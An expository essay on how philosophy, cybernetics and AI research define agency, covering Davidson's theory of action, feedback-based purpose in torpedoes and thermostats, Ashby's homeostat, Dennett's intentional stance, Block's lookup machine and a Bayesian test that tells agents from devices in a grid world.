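# Agents and mere objects: definitions of agency in cybernetics, optimisation and the philosophy of biology

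## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An agent is a system that acts towards goals, while a mere object, such as a stone, only has things happen to it. A person is an agent, and most people would say a cat is too. Philosophers since Aristotle, engineers since the 1940s and a growing number of biologists have tried to define the difference precisely. They mostly agree about cats and stones but disagree about thermostats, bacteria and computer programs.

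A cat that leaps from a wall onto a mouse and a stone that drops from the same wall obey the same physics. Yet it helps to know that the cat was after the mouse, and there is nothing comparable to know about the stone. If the mouse had been two metres further along, the cat would have walked along the wall before jumping, but the stone would have landed in the same place.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, turns this into a puzzle. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, it seems that no agent ever makes anything happen. The same laws also hold in a volume of space with a human in it and in one without, yet the two volumes differ. Biehl notes, for example, that the one without humans is usually far less dangerous. The word "agent" names that difference, whatever it turns out to be. Biehl accepts these laws and looks for the difference in how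 some of the systems that obey them behave.

The difference between an action and something that merely happens to a body may not be visible in the motion itself. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, compare a person who dives off a cliff with a person who falls off it. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity, air friction and wind dominate both descents, and a statistical measure of influence could hardly tell them apart without a large sample of nearly identical falls. The dive is still an action. It differs from the fall because it began with muscle movements that changed the diver's relation to the ground, and because it had an aim.

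The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in a much looser sense of the word, agents are almost everywhere, since anything that changes something else acts on it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* trace the earliest known English use to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where the word had this loose sense of "a force capable of acting on matter". A fire is an agent in this sense when it burns a log. The dispute is about the further sense in which ants act when they build a nest.

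### The standard account of action

The best-known proposal comes from the philosophy of action, the field that asks what makes an event something a person does. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the question its classic form when he asked what remains of my raising my arm if one takes away the fact that my arm goes up. Donald Davidson gave an answer in 1963 that became, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Roughly, an event is an action if the person's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way.

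Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason, and claimed that it causes the visit. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, but not gone for that reason. Both pairs make sense of the visit, but only the first is why he went. Davidson held that only causation could distinguish them. Some opponents distinguish them by asking what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped selling soda or stopped cutting hair. They deny that the answer depends on causal relations between Larry's mental states and his movements.

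A single event can have many descriptions. Someone flips a switch, and in doing so turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts these as one event, which is an action because it is intentional under at least one description. Alerting the burglar is therefore something the person did, though not intentionally.

The phrase "in the right way" has been the hardest to explain. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement that satisfies the desire, but he did not let go on purpose. Some philosophers reply that a real action must be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go, for example, would have moved his hand differently on a stickier rope. Harry Frankfurt instead required the agent to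 guide the movement while it happens. Neither sensitivity nor guidance obviously requires beliefs, so a machine might also meet the conditions meant to rescue the account.

For anything simpler than a person, the account replaces the question of whether it acts with the question of whether it has beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that only language users have them. He argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and that this requires thought about thoughts. Since he defined all action in terms of intentional action, he seems committed to saying that a cat stalking a bird does not act. Adina Roskies replies, in *Davidson on Believers*, that "concept of belief" can mean several things and that no single meaning makes all of Davidson's premises true. Helen Steward objects to the link between action and reasons. She cites research suggesting that children ascribe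 agency before they ascribe belief, and infers that there is a more basic, less demanding idea of agency. That evidence bears more directly on the concept of agency than on whether cats act. Other critics ask what human agency could have developed from, in evolution or in early childhood, if nothing without language acts.

Even if cats have beliefs and desires, harder cases remain undecided. A bacterium swims towards sugar, but it may not want the sugar. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. A payroll program stores a number that represents someone's salary. Whether that number is a belief depends on one's theory of belief, and the same is true of a thermostat's setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of the standard account can treat it as a theory of intentional agency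 only, and accept simpler kinds of agency that need no mental representation. This leaves open what the simpler kinds do require.

### Terms

Definitions of agency share a small vocabulary. A *system* is whatever part of the world one is asking about, and its *environment* is everything else that can affect it or be affected by it. A goldfish's environment includes the water, the bowl and the hand that drops the food.

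The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it will do next. A pendulum's state is its angle, its speed and the direction of its swing. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum hanging straight down may be at rest or in mid-swing.

In the thin sense that most of these authors start from, a *goal* is an outcome that a system tends towards from many starting points and despite disturbances. A homing pigeon reaches its loft whether its owner releases it to the north or to the south, even if a gust blows it off course. This sense of the word does not imply that the pigeon has the loft in mind.

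*Negative feedback* is a loop in which the gap between the present state and a target drives a change that shrinks the gap. The float in a toilet cistern works like this. When the water is low the float hangs low and holds the valve open; as the water rises, the float rises with it and closes the valve. If *x* is the water level, *x*\* the full level and *k* a positive number that depends on the valve, a simple model of the filling cistern is

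d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*x*\* − *x*).

The further the water is below the mark, the faster it rises, and it stops at the mark. If the valve halves the gap every ten seconds, a gap of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If someone scoops out a cupful, the water starts rising again. The loop is called "negative" because the change reduces the gap. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the loop amplifies the sound instead, and it grows into a howl.

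A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does given what it has observed. A night watchman's policy might be to telephone the police if the alarm sounds and otherwise to walk the corridors. The policy specifies the response to an alarm even if none ever sounds, so it contains more than any record of what the watchman did.

A system has *normativity* if there are standards by which its own activity can succeed or fail. For example, a cat fails when it jumps at a mouse and misses. Barandiaran and colleagues write that planets, by contrast, cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature.

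### Four questions for every definition

A test for agency could be based on behaviour, inner mechanism or origin. In Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. One naturally says that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. Suppose someone then finds that one fairly simple physical mechanism ties the tongue's movement to the fly's distance and position. Bennett expects thoughtful people to conclude that the talk of wanting and thinking was wrong, although the chameleon behaves just as it did before. If they are right, behaviour cannot be the whole test. But a cat's hunting also has some mechanism behind it, so the objection must be that the chameleon's mechanism is single and simple. A defender of behavioural tests can reply that this simplicity would eventually show in the chameleon's behaviour if flies appeared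 in enough unusual positions. Under a test of origin, two physically identical devices could differ in agency because one evolved and the other was made in a factory.

The line between a system and its environment may be drawn by an observer or by the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Nothing in the objects sets them apart from the rest of the office. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that all artefacts get their identity from outside in this way, whereas a living thing has an identity of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues add that leaving the line to an observer threatens a regress, because the observer is also an agent and so needs a second observer to mark it off, who needs a third, and so on. The regress is an objection to using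 observers to explain how agents come to exist at all. It is a much weaker objection to an engineer who wants to predict a machine's behaviour and draws the line wherever prediction works best.

Definitions also differ over where the goals come from. A kettle boils water because its maker and its owner want hot water, while the cat hunts on nobody's behalf. The roboticist Randall Beer's 1995 definition allowed an agent to pursue "internal or external goals". Barandiaran and colleagues disagree. They argue that unless a system generates or sustains its own norms, an outsider is only judging it by the outsider's standards. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain how natural selection fits in, since it shaped the cat's appetite for mice before the cat was born. It is not obvious why that appetite should count as the cat's own goal when the purpose a designer gave the kettle does not count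 as the kettle's.

The remaining questions are whether agency is a fact about the system or about whoever describes it, and whether it comes in degrees. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) holds that a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it. But most defenders of the standard account hold that an agent must have the right inner states, however useful the description is. They can point out that people ascribe minds freely. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers of a film of moving geometrical shapes described the shapes as wanting and intending things. On the question of degrees, Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can be present more weakly or more strongly. However, a scale of agency makes sense only if there is one property to measure, and the philosopher Samir Okasha finds several distinct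 concepts of agency in biology.

### Agents, subjects and moral status

Calling something an *agent* is a claim about what it does. A *subject* has a point of view, meaning that the world appears to it in some way or that it feels something. Something has *moral status* if its interests count for their own sake when others decide how to treat it. People and cats plausibly fit all three descriptions, so the terms are easy to confuse.

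An agent and a subject of experience need not be the same thing. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the kitten is the agent, since the mother does the work. The kitten presumably still feels the warmth. A company signs contracts and pursues profits, and philosophers who study collective agency take seriously the idea that it acts as a group, but few people suppose that it feels anything. The distinction matters for moral status, which some people base on the capacity to suffer, and so on being a subject, while others base it on autonomy, which requires a fairly demanding kind of agency. On either view, calling a thermostat an agent does not imply that anyone could wrong it.

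Barandiaran and colleagues favour the word "agency" partly because it describes a behaving system without the endless disputes about "conscious being" and "cognitive subject". But their account requires that an agent's activity make some "sense" for the agent itself, which may reintroduce the idea that an agent has a point of view.

### Too broad and too narrow

A definition of agency can be too broad. "Whatever acts on matter" includes fire, and "whatever tends to the same outcome from many starting points" includes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Biehl faces this difficulty before he gets to agency, when he asks what makes something a single entity. He proposes that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. This fits living things, since one seldom finds half of one, but it also fits soap bubbles, so being an entity cannot be enough to make something an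 agent.

A definition can also exclude clear cases, as Davidson's seems to exclude the cat. Correcting one fault easily produces the other. Requiring language, for example, excludes the marble but also every wild animal. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the task as balancing the word's existing meaning, in science and in everyday life, against the precision that research needs. They accept that later findings may force them to revise their own definition.

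Counterexamples count against a definition of agency only when the case is clear. Nearly everyone will see a reason to change a definition that implies a stone is an agent or a cat is not, but a critic who objects that a definition includes thermostats still has to argue that thermostats are not agents.

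## A target-seeking torpedo: purpose as feedback

Some torpedoes steer by sound. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, much as a cat turns after a mouse. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, took this likeness seriously. They proposed a single account of purpose for machines, animals and people, and built it on negative feedback. ("Teleology" means explanation by ends or purposes.)

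Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow tried during the war to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

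Feedback was much older than the 1943 paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, goes back to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) reports that the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was already asking in 1917 whether a thermostat's adjustments amount to purpose. The 1943 paper applied the idea far more widely, and the new field of cybernetics grew up around it.

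### The tree of behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats each object it studies as a closed box. The object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. "Behaviour" is any change in the object relative to its surroundings. The paper leaves out what is inside the box so that it can compare a cat with a torpedo. Nearly everything behaves in this sense, so the paper then has to divide behaviour into kinds.

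Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown object is passive because the thrower supplies the energy. A soaring bird is also passive, because it controls energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and purposeless, or random, if not. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo reaches a ship. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but it calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", not an arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, but not which muscles to contract, how far or in what order.

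Many machines have no purpose in this sense, even if their makers had one. A roulette wheel is designed to stop at random. A clock runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition, and it keeps going after it reaches noon. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so the goal lies in how the gun is used. The torpedo does have a purpose in this sense, because its own mechanism steers it to the target, even when the target moves. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

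"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal adjust it along the way. It reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour under continuing feedback control. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Nor does the movement of a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp, if the machine is insensitive to light. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake. Nahas suggests that the snake needs a signal from the frog only to start the strike, while teleological behaviour needs signals throughout. On this reading the snake's strike can still count as purposeful, but the machine's movement cannot, because the machine never detects the lamp.

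Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse will be, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes more. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many of these predictions they can combine.

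### One correction, and how it can fail

Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose, and the ship lies 10 degrees to the right. The right microphone picks up more noise than the left. The difference drives a motor that moves the rudder, so the torpedo turns right without needing a map of the ship's position. If it corrects half of the remaining error every second, the ship is only 5 degrees off its nose after one second. The difference in noise is now smaller, so the torpedo turns only 2.5 degrees in the next second.

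If the ship's movement adds 2 degrees to the error every second, the error goes from 10 to 7, then to 5.5 and 4.75. It settles at 4, where each turn of 2 degrees only cancels the ship's movement, so the torpedo always points slightly behind the ship. A torpedo that also predicted the ship's movement could turn an extra 2 degrees each second and remove the lag.

Feedback can also be too strong. If the ship stays still and the torpedo turns through *k* times the error at each step, then

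new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

With *k* = 0.5 the error halves. With *k* = 1.5 the torpedo overshoots, but the errors still shrink: 10, −5, 2.5, where the minus sign means that the ship is now on the left. With *k* = 2.5 the errors grow (10, −15, 22.5), so the torpedo swings wider each time and misses.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients have no obvious problem at rest. But when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is probably their best argument for studying animals and machines together, because the comparison gave them a hypothesis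 about the brain that physiologists could test.

### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the definitions were far too broad. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the definitions leave "correlation" undefined. The word ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related, and it is hard to think of a final condition that isn't related to anything.

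Nahas reports two of his counterexamples. A roulette wheel with a weight added to it always comes to rest in the same position. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January reaches a final condition that coincides with the start of the year. Under the 1943 definition, both seem to have acquired a purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They conceded his point about the roulette wheel. Nahas explains that they revised their tree so that passive things could also be purposeful, and gave the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. But they insisted that one must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts.

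They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether the car had a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses this passage as an epigraph.

It makes very little difference to the man on the road. If he dodges behind a tree, the car will come round it in either case. The example also suggests a way to exclude the broken clock. The car's path depends on the man's, so if he had gone left, the car would have gone left too. The clock's final condition matched the start of the new year but didn't depend on it, since the clock would have stopped when it did even if the new year had begun an hour later.

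The compass needle is harder to exclude. When pushed off north in either direction, it swings back, so it corrects its errors about as well as the torpedo does. Rosenblueth and Wiener could consistently accept that the needle has a purpose, or they could exclude it because it is passive. But then only the source of energy would separate the needle from the torpedo, and it is not clear why that should matter so much to purpose.

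The car's behaviour may also fail to reveal the driver's purpose. A driver who only wanted to frighten the man, and meant to brake at the last moment, would drive the same way until then. Taylor's own definition of purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behaviour will bring it about. This is close to the account of action that Davidson later made standard, and it raises the same difficulty about simple animals.

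I think the car shows that we can often predict purposeful behaviour without knowing whether a person is behind it. It does not show that a person's purpose is nothing more than such behaviour. The 1943 paper does not consistently treat purpose as behaviour alone, since a "physiological fact" about voluntary action is a fact about what goes on inside the body.

### A search for something that is not there

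A person may search a drawer for a pin that isn't there. The search is purposeful, but there is no pin to send a signal, and the searcher will never reach a final condition correlated with one. Perry raised this case in 1918, as Nahas recounts, and Taylor later raised the same difficulty against cybernetics. Perry answered that the pin is a hypothetical complement to the search, like a key that would fit a certain lock if the key existed. This moved the goal from the surroundings into a "propensity" of the searcher, but Perry never made it quite clear what a propensity was.

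A defender of feedback can reply that the signal need not come from the goal. A thermostat in a cold room has no warm air to guide it, so it compares the room's temperature with a setting. The searcher could similarly compare each object in the drawer with an inner standard for pins. This reply is reasonable, but it puts the goal inside the system, where an observer who studies only inputs and outputs cannot see it directly.

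Other writers tried to define goal-directedness without any target object. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed what he called directive correlation, in which an earlier event affects both the response and the circumstances, and the two keep matching in the way the outcome requires over a range of variations in that event. For example, when a striker kicks a ball to the left and the goalkeeper dives left and saves it, the kick affects both the ball's path and the keeper's dive. If the striker had kicked to the right, both would have changed and still matched. A keeper who always dives left may make the same save, but his dive does not meet the definition.

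The outcome can be one without a target, such as a tightrope walker staying upright. But the response and the circumstances must produce that outcome, so the hopeless hunt for the pin still does not meet the definition.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite relied instead on plasticity, the range of circumstances in which a system's behaviour would lead to the same end. The hunt through the empty drawer can still have finding a pin as its goal, because it would have succeeded in many other drawers. But as Israel Scheffler objected in 1959, a single piece of behaviour would also lead to different ends in different circumstances. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole would catch a mouse if one came out. It might also drink some cream if someone put a saucer beside it, yet it is not crouching there for cream. A single failed hunt may not show an observer which end is the goal. Further observation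 may help, because a person hunting for a pin does not usually stop on finding a button.

Ernest Nagel added persistence, in which the system keeps to its goal because changes in one part make up for disturbances elsewhere. When the air grows colder, for example, the blood vessels in a person's skin narrow and the muscles start to shiver. Since a pendulum also returns to rest after a push, Nagel required the controlling variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one must not fix the value of another at the same moment. The pendulum fails this test because the displacement of its bob fixes the force that pulls it back, and the compass needle fails for the same reason. Air temperature and the width of the blood vessels could in principle occur in any combination, even though in a healthy body the width soon changes with the temperature.

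Nagel's condition gives a better reason for excluding the compass than its lack of an energy source, but it is hard to apply. In a toilet cistern, a rigid rod makes the height of the float fix the opening of the valve. The two might still be called independent because a plumber could disconnect the rod, whereas nobody can disconnect a compass needle from magnetism. But this difference lies in how the parts connect, which an observer could not learn just by watching an intact cistern fill. The condition is therefore hard to reconcile with the rule that purpose must be observable in the behaviour itself. The result also depends on the choice of variables, since a pendulum's position and speed at a given moment are independent.

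### Ashby's homeostat

All these systems correct their errors by a fixed rule. If a mechanic swapped the torpedo's wires, noise on the right would turn it left, and an error of 10 degrees would grow to 15 and then to 22.5. The torpedo could not correct the wiring. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from such faults.

It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the others, and that current pushed their magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the four magnets might settle near the centre or drive one another to the ends of their range.

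Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as its body temperature. In the homeostat, the positions of the magnets represented these variables. As long as a magnet stayed within its limits, its unit's connections stayed the same. If it strayed outside them, a switch in the unit stepped to another setting, which changed the connections. Ashby had chosen the settings using random numbers, so a new one was as likely to make things worse as better. If the magnet remained out of bounds, the switch stepped again. Once the magnet came back within its limits, the stepping stopped and the machine kept its current connections. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, and the machine would run through settings until it found one that made it stable again.

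Simple feedback changes what a system does in response to an error, while the homeostat's resetting loop changes the policy that determines the response. The designer needs to know which policies the homeostat should try and when it should stop, but not which one will work. Pickering (2023), in *What Is Agency?*, writes that a thermostat responds to its environment while a homeostat "interrogates" it. That word may overstate what the homeostat does, since its switch registers only whether the magnet is within its limits.

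The search is also limited. Pickering notes that each unit had 25 possible inner states, so four units had 25⁴ = 390,625 together, and the homeostat only suggests an open-ended search without performing one. Random search becomes slow as systems grow. If one setting in 50 works, a unit needs about 50 tries on average. Ten units that all had to find a working setting at the same moment would need about 50¹⁰ tries, nearly a hundred million billion. From such calculations, Ashby concluded that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can settle more or less separately. He later worked with Roger Conant on the good regulator theorem, which concerns whether a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

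### Whose purpose the torpedo serves

A navy chooses the torpedo's targets, just as Ashby chose the limits for his magnets. If an enemy captured the torpedo and fired it at the ship that had carried it, the feedback would work just as well. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo's purpose intrinsic because its own mechanism steers it to the target. Hans Jonas objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out, and Nahas agrees, arguing that a goal must originate in an agent to whom it belongs. A cybernetician could answer that Jonas has changed the question, because feedback can explain how the torpedo reaches the ship without explaining why anyone wants the ship sunk.

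Even so, the difference matters for defining what makes something an agent. Nobody set the limits on a cat's body temperature, and the cat dies if its temperature strays too far outside them, which is why some later writers look for the source of goals in self-maintenance. Reaching the ship does not help the torpedo keep going, because it blows up when it gets there.

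## A thermostat: agency as the description that predicts best

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls a degree below its setting, and off when the room rises a degree above it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that people can properly ascribe beliefs to such a device. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. On his account the thermostat has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. It also need not understand the concept of cold, because "too cold" is a phrase in the language of the people who describe it.

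McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that beliefs add little to the study of a single thermostat, whose mechanism is easy to follow, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. Beliefs add more to the study of thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms and one with an electronic sensor.

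Ascribing beliefs to a machine can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was in error, and the cause was a stuck valve. The same method works on a shared computer that won't run someone's program. The system may "believe" that it has just run the program, or that the user has exhausted a quota, and an engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code. Even a complete listing of the code may not help much, since a full simulation could be a billion times too slow.

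McCarthy did not ascribe beliefs to everything. He found it hard to ascribe any to a car, though a car is more complicated than a thermostat. He preferred a smaller set of beliefs to a larger one if it accounted for a thing's behaviour equally well, so he ascribed none to a stone. He later answered people who thought thermostats too trivial to include by saying that, by their reasoning, the number system might as well start at two, because nobody needs numbers to count a single thing.

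### The intentional stance

Dennett made usefulness the test of whether something has beliefs. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

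Physics could in principle predict a chess computer's next move, but nobody can follow the current through billions of transistors during a game. Someone could work through the program's code by hand, but this would take far longer than the game. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the position and wants to win can often predict its move in seconds. If she leaves her queen undefended, she can expect to lose it. She will sometimes be wrong, because the computer may play badly or calculate further ahead than she does, but she has no better method in the time available.

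Taking this stance towards a stone is no use. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the parabola directly. Dennett makes a similar point about a lectern in "True Believers" (1981). We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

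The thermostat falls somewhere in between. Dennett pointed out that its beliefs are barely about heat, since the same switch could control the water level in a tank. He then imagined a thermostat that could also watch the room through a camera, check the boiler and order more fuel. Each new connection to the world would narrow down what its beliefs could be about. Dennett found no point in this progression where real beliefs first appear. In his view, having beliefs and desires is just being something whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance.

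### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) uses an argument about data compression to answer the objection that this makes agency depend on the observer, since different observers might find different descriptions useful. For example, a faulty printer might print a picture of black and white bands, made of 900 dots, with one dot in ten flipped at random. Recording every dot takes 900 bits. Listing the exceptions takes about 420 bits and describing the bands takes a few more, and together these are enough to rebuild the picture exactly. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anybody has found that description. If the printer flips half the dots, the list of exceptions takes as many bits as the dots themselves, and no pattern is left.

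"She wants to win" likewise summarises many chess moves, with the blunders listed as exceptions. How much this shortens the description depends on the moves, and a spectator who ignores her goal will lose bets to one who considers it. Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Earth. They could foresee every finger movement as a man dialled his stockbroker to buy shares. But unless they also took the intentional stance, they would miss that he could have placed the same order by letter or by shouting across the room, with the same effect on the market.

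Observers may still choose different descriptions of the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a more complicated pattern with fewer. Dennett accepted that both patterns can be real, and that there may be no further fact about which of them gives someone's true beliefs. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who took beliefs to be definite states inside the head, could not accept this. But even they can agree that the patterns are not entirely up to the observer, because no observer can describe a random chess player's moves more briefly than by listing them.

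However, a real pattern is not enough for agency. Records of falling stones also compress well, into a parabola and a few measurements. To tell the cat from the stone, one has to compare a description in terms of goals with one that leaves goals out, and see whether the first predicts better.

### A machine that only looks up answers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour could not settle such questions. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When they answer, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, but it only searches a list. Block thought that it had no more intelligence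 than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers was that of its programmers.

One can make the same objection about agency. A lookup table could play chess by storing one good move for every position, without ever comparing moves or looking ahead. An opponent could predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, just as she would with an ordinary chess computer. If the table is not an agent, being predictable in this way is not sufficient for agency.

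Dennett and others replied that no such machine could exist. If a person could choose among just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need an answer for 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything small enough to build must produce its answers without storing them all, which may well involve something like thinking. Block had anticipated this objection and replied that the machine only needed to be conceivable, because if intelligence is simply a capacity for certain behaviour, anything with that capacity is intelligent, however large it is.

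Block's reply succeeds against the claim that agency consists only in behaviour, but it does not show that behaviour is poor evidence of agency among things that can exist. As with Bennett's chameleon, people change their minds about the table because they learn how it works inside.

### Agents and devices in a grid

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They imagine an observer who watches a system and has two families of hypotheses about it. In the first family are *devices*, rules that map what the system has observed directly to what it does. The second contains *agents*, which pursue some goal and usually choose the best action for it. The observer starts out thinking that the two families are equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule:

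*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *G*(*y* | *x*) / [*D*(*y* | *x*) + *G*(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the sequence of inputs that the system received and *y* the sequence of outputs that it gave. *G*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the goal-pursuers, taken together, would give those outputs in response to those inputs, and *D*(*y* | *x*) is the same for the devices. Each is a weighted average over its family:

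*D*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*d*) *d*(*y* | *x*),

*G*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*u*) *π*(*y* | *x*, *u*).

In the first sum, *d* is a particular device, *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigns to the outputs, and *w*(*d*) is the weight the observer gives it in advance. In the second, *u* is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it serves a goal. *π*(*y* | *x*, *u*) is the probability that a mostly rational pursuer of *u* would have acted this way, and *w*(*u*) is the weight of that goal. The two prior probabilities are both ½, so they cancel.

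Orseau and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device's move depends only on what is in the cell ahead and which way the triangle last moved. These combine in 24 ways, so 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion, assign one move to each combination. The calculation also allows for random departures from the rules. The first time a combination comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that combination recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The probability of a given move on all of the first six occasions is 1/84.

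The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. The observer does not know how often the agent makes mistakes, so the calculation averages over every possible error rate. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. For an agent seeking the red balloon, the average probability of this path is 1/21. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, so the probability across all the agents is at least 1/84. If the moves were pure guesses, it would be about one in a trillion.

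Since such probabilities are tiny, Orseau and colleagues report their negative logarithms, in units called nats. A lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
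| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds for each row are e raised to the difference between the larger number and the smaller. For the straight path the difference is 6.85 nats, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For the circling it is 19.47 nats, or about 285 million to 1 that the triangle is a device. The roundabout route still counts as an agent's, even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there.

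On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the devices did, scoring 92.14 nats against 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agents' score fell to 30.30.

The random walk shows a limit of the method. Guessing each of the 100 moves with a probability of 1/4 would have given a total loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63 nats, so both families did slightly worse than guessing. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. It compares only these two families, so one always gets the higher probability, even when neither predicts better than guessing.

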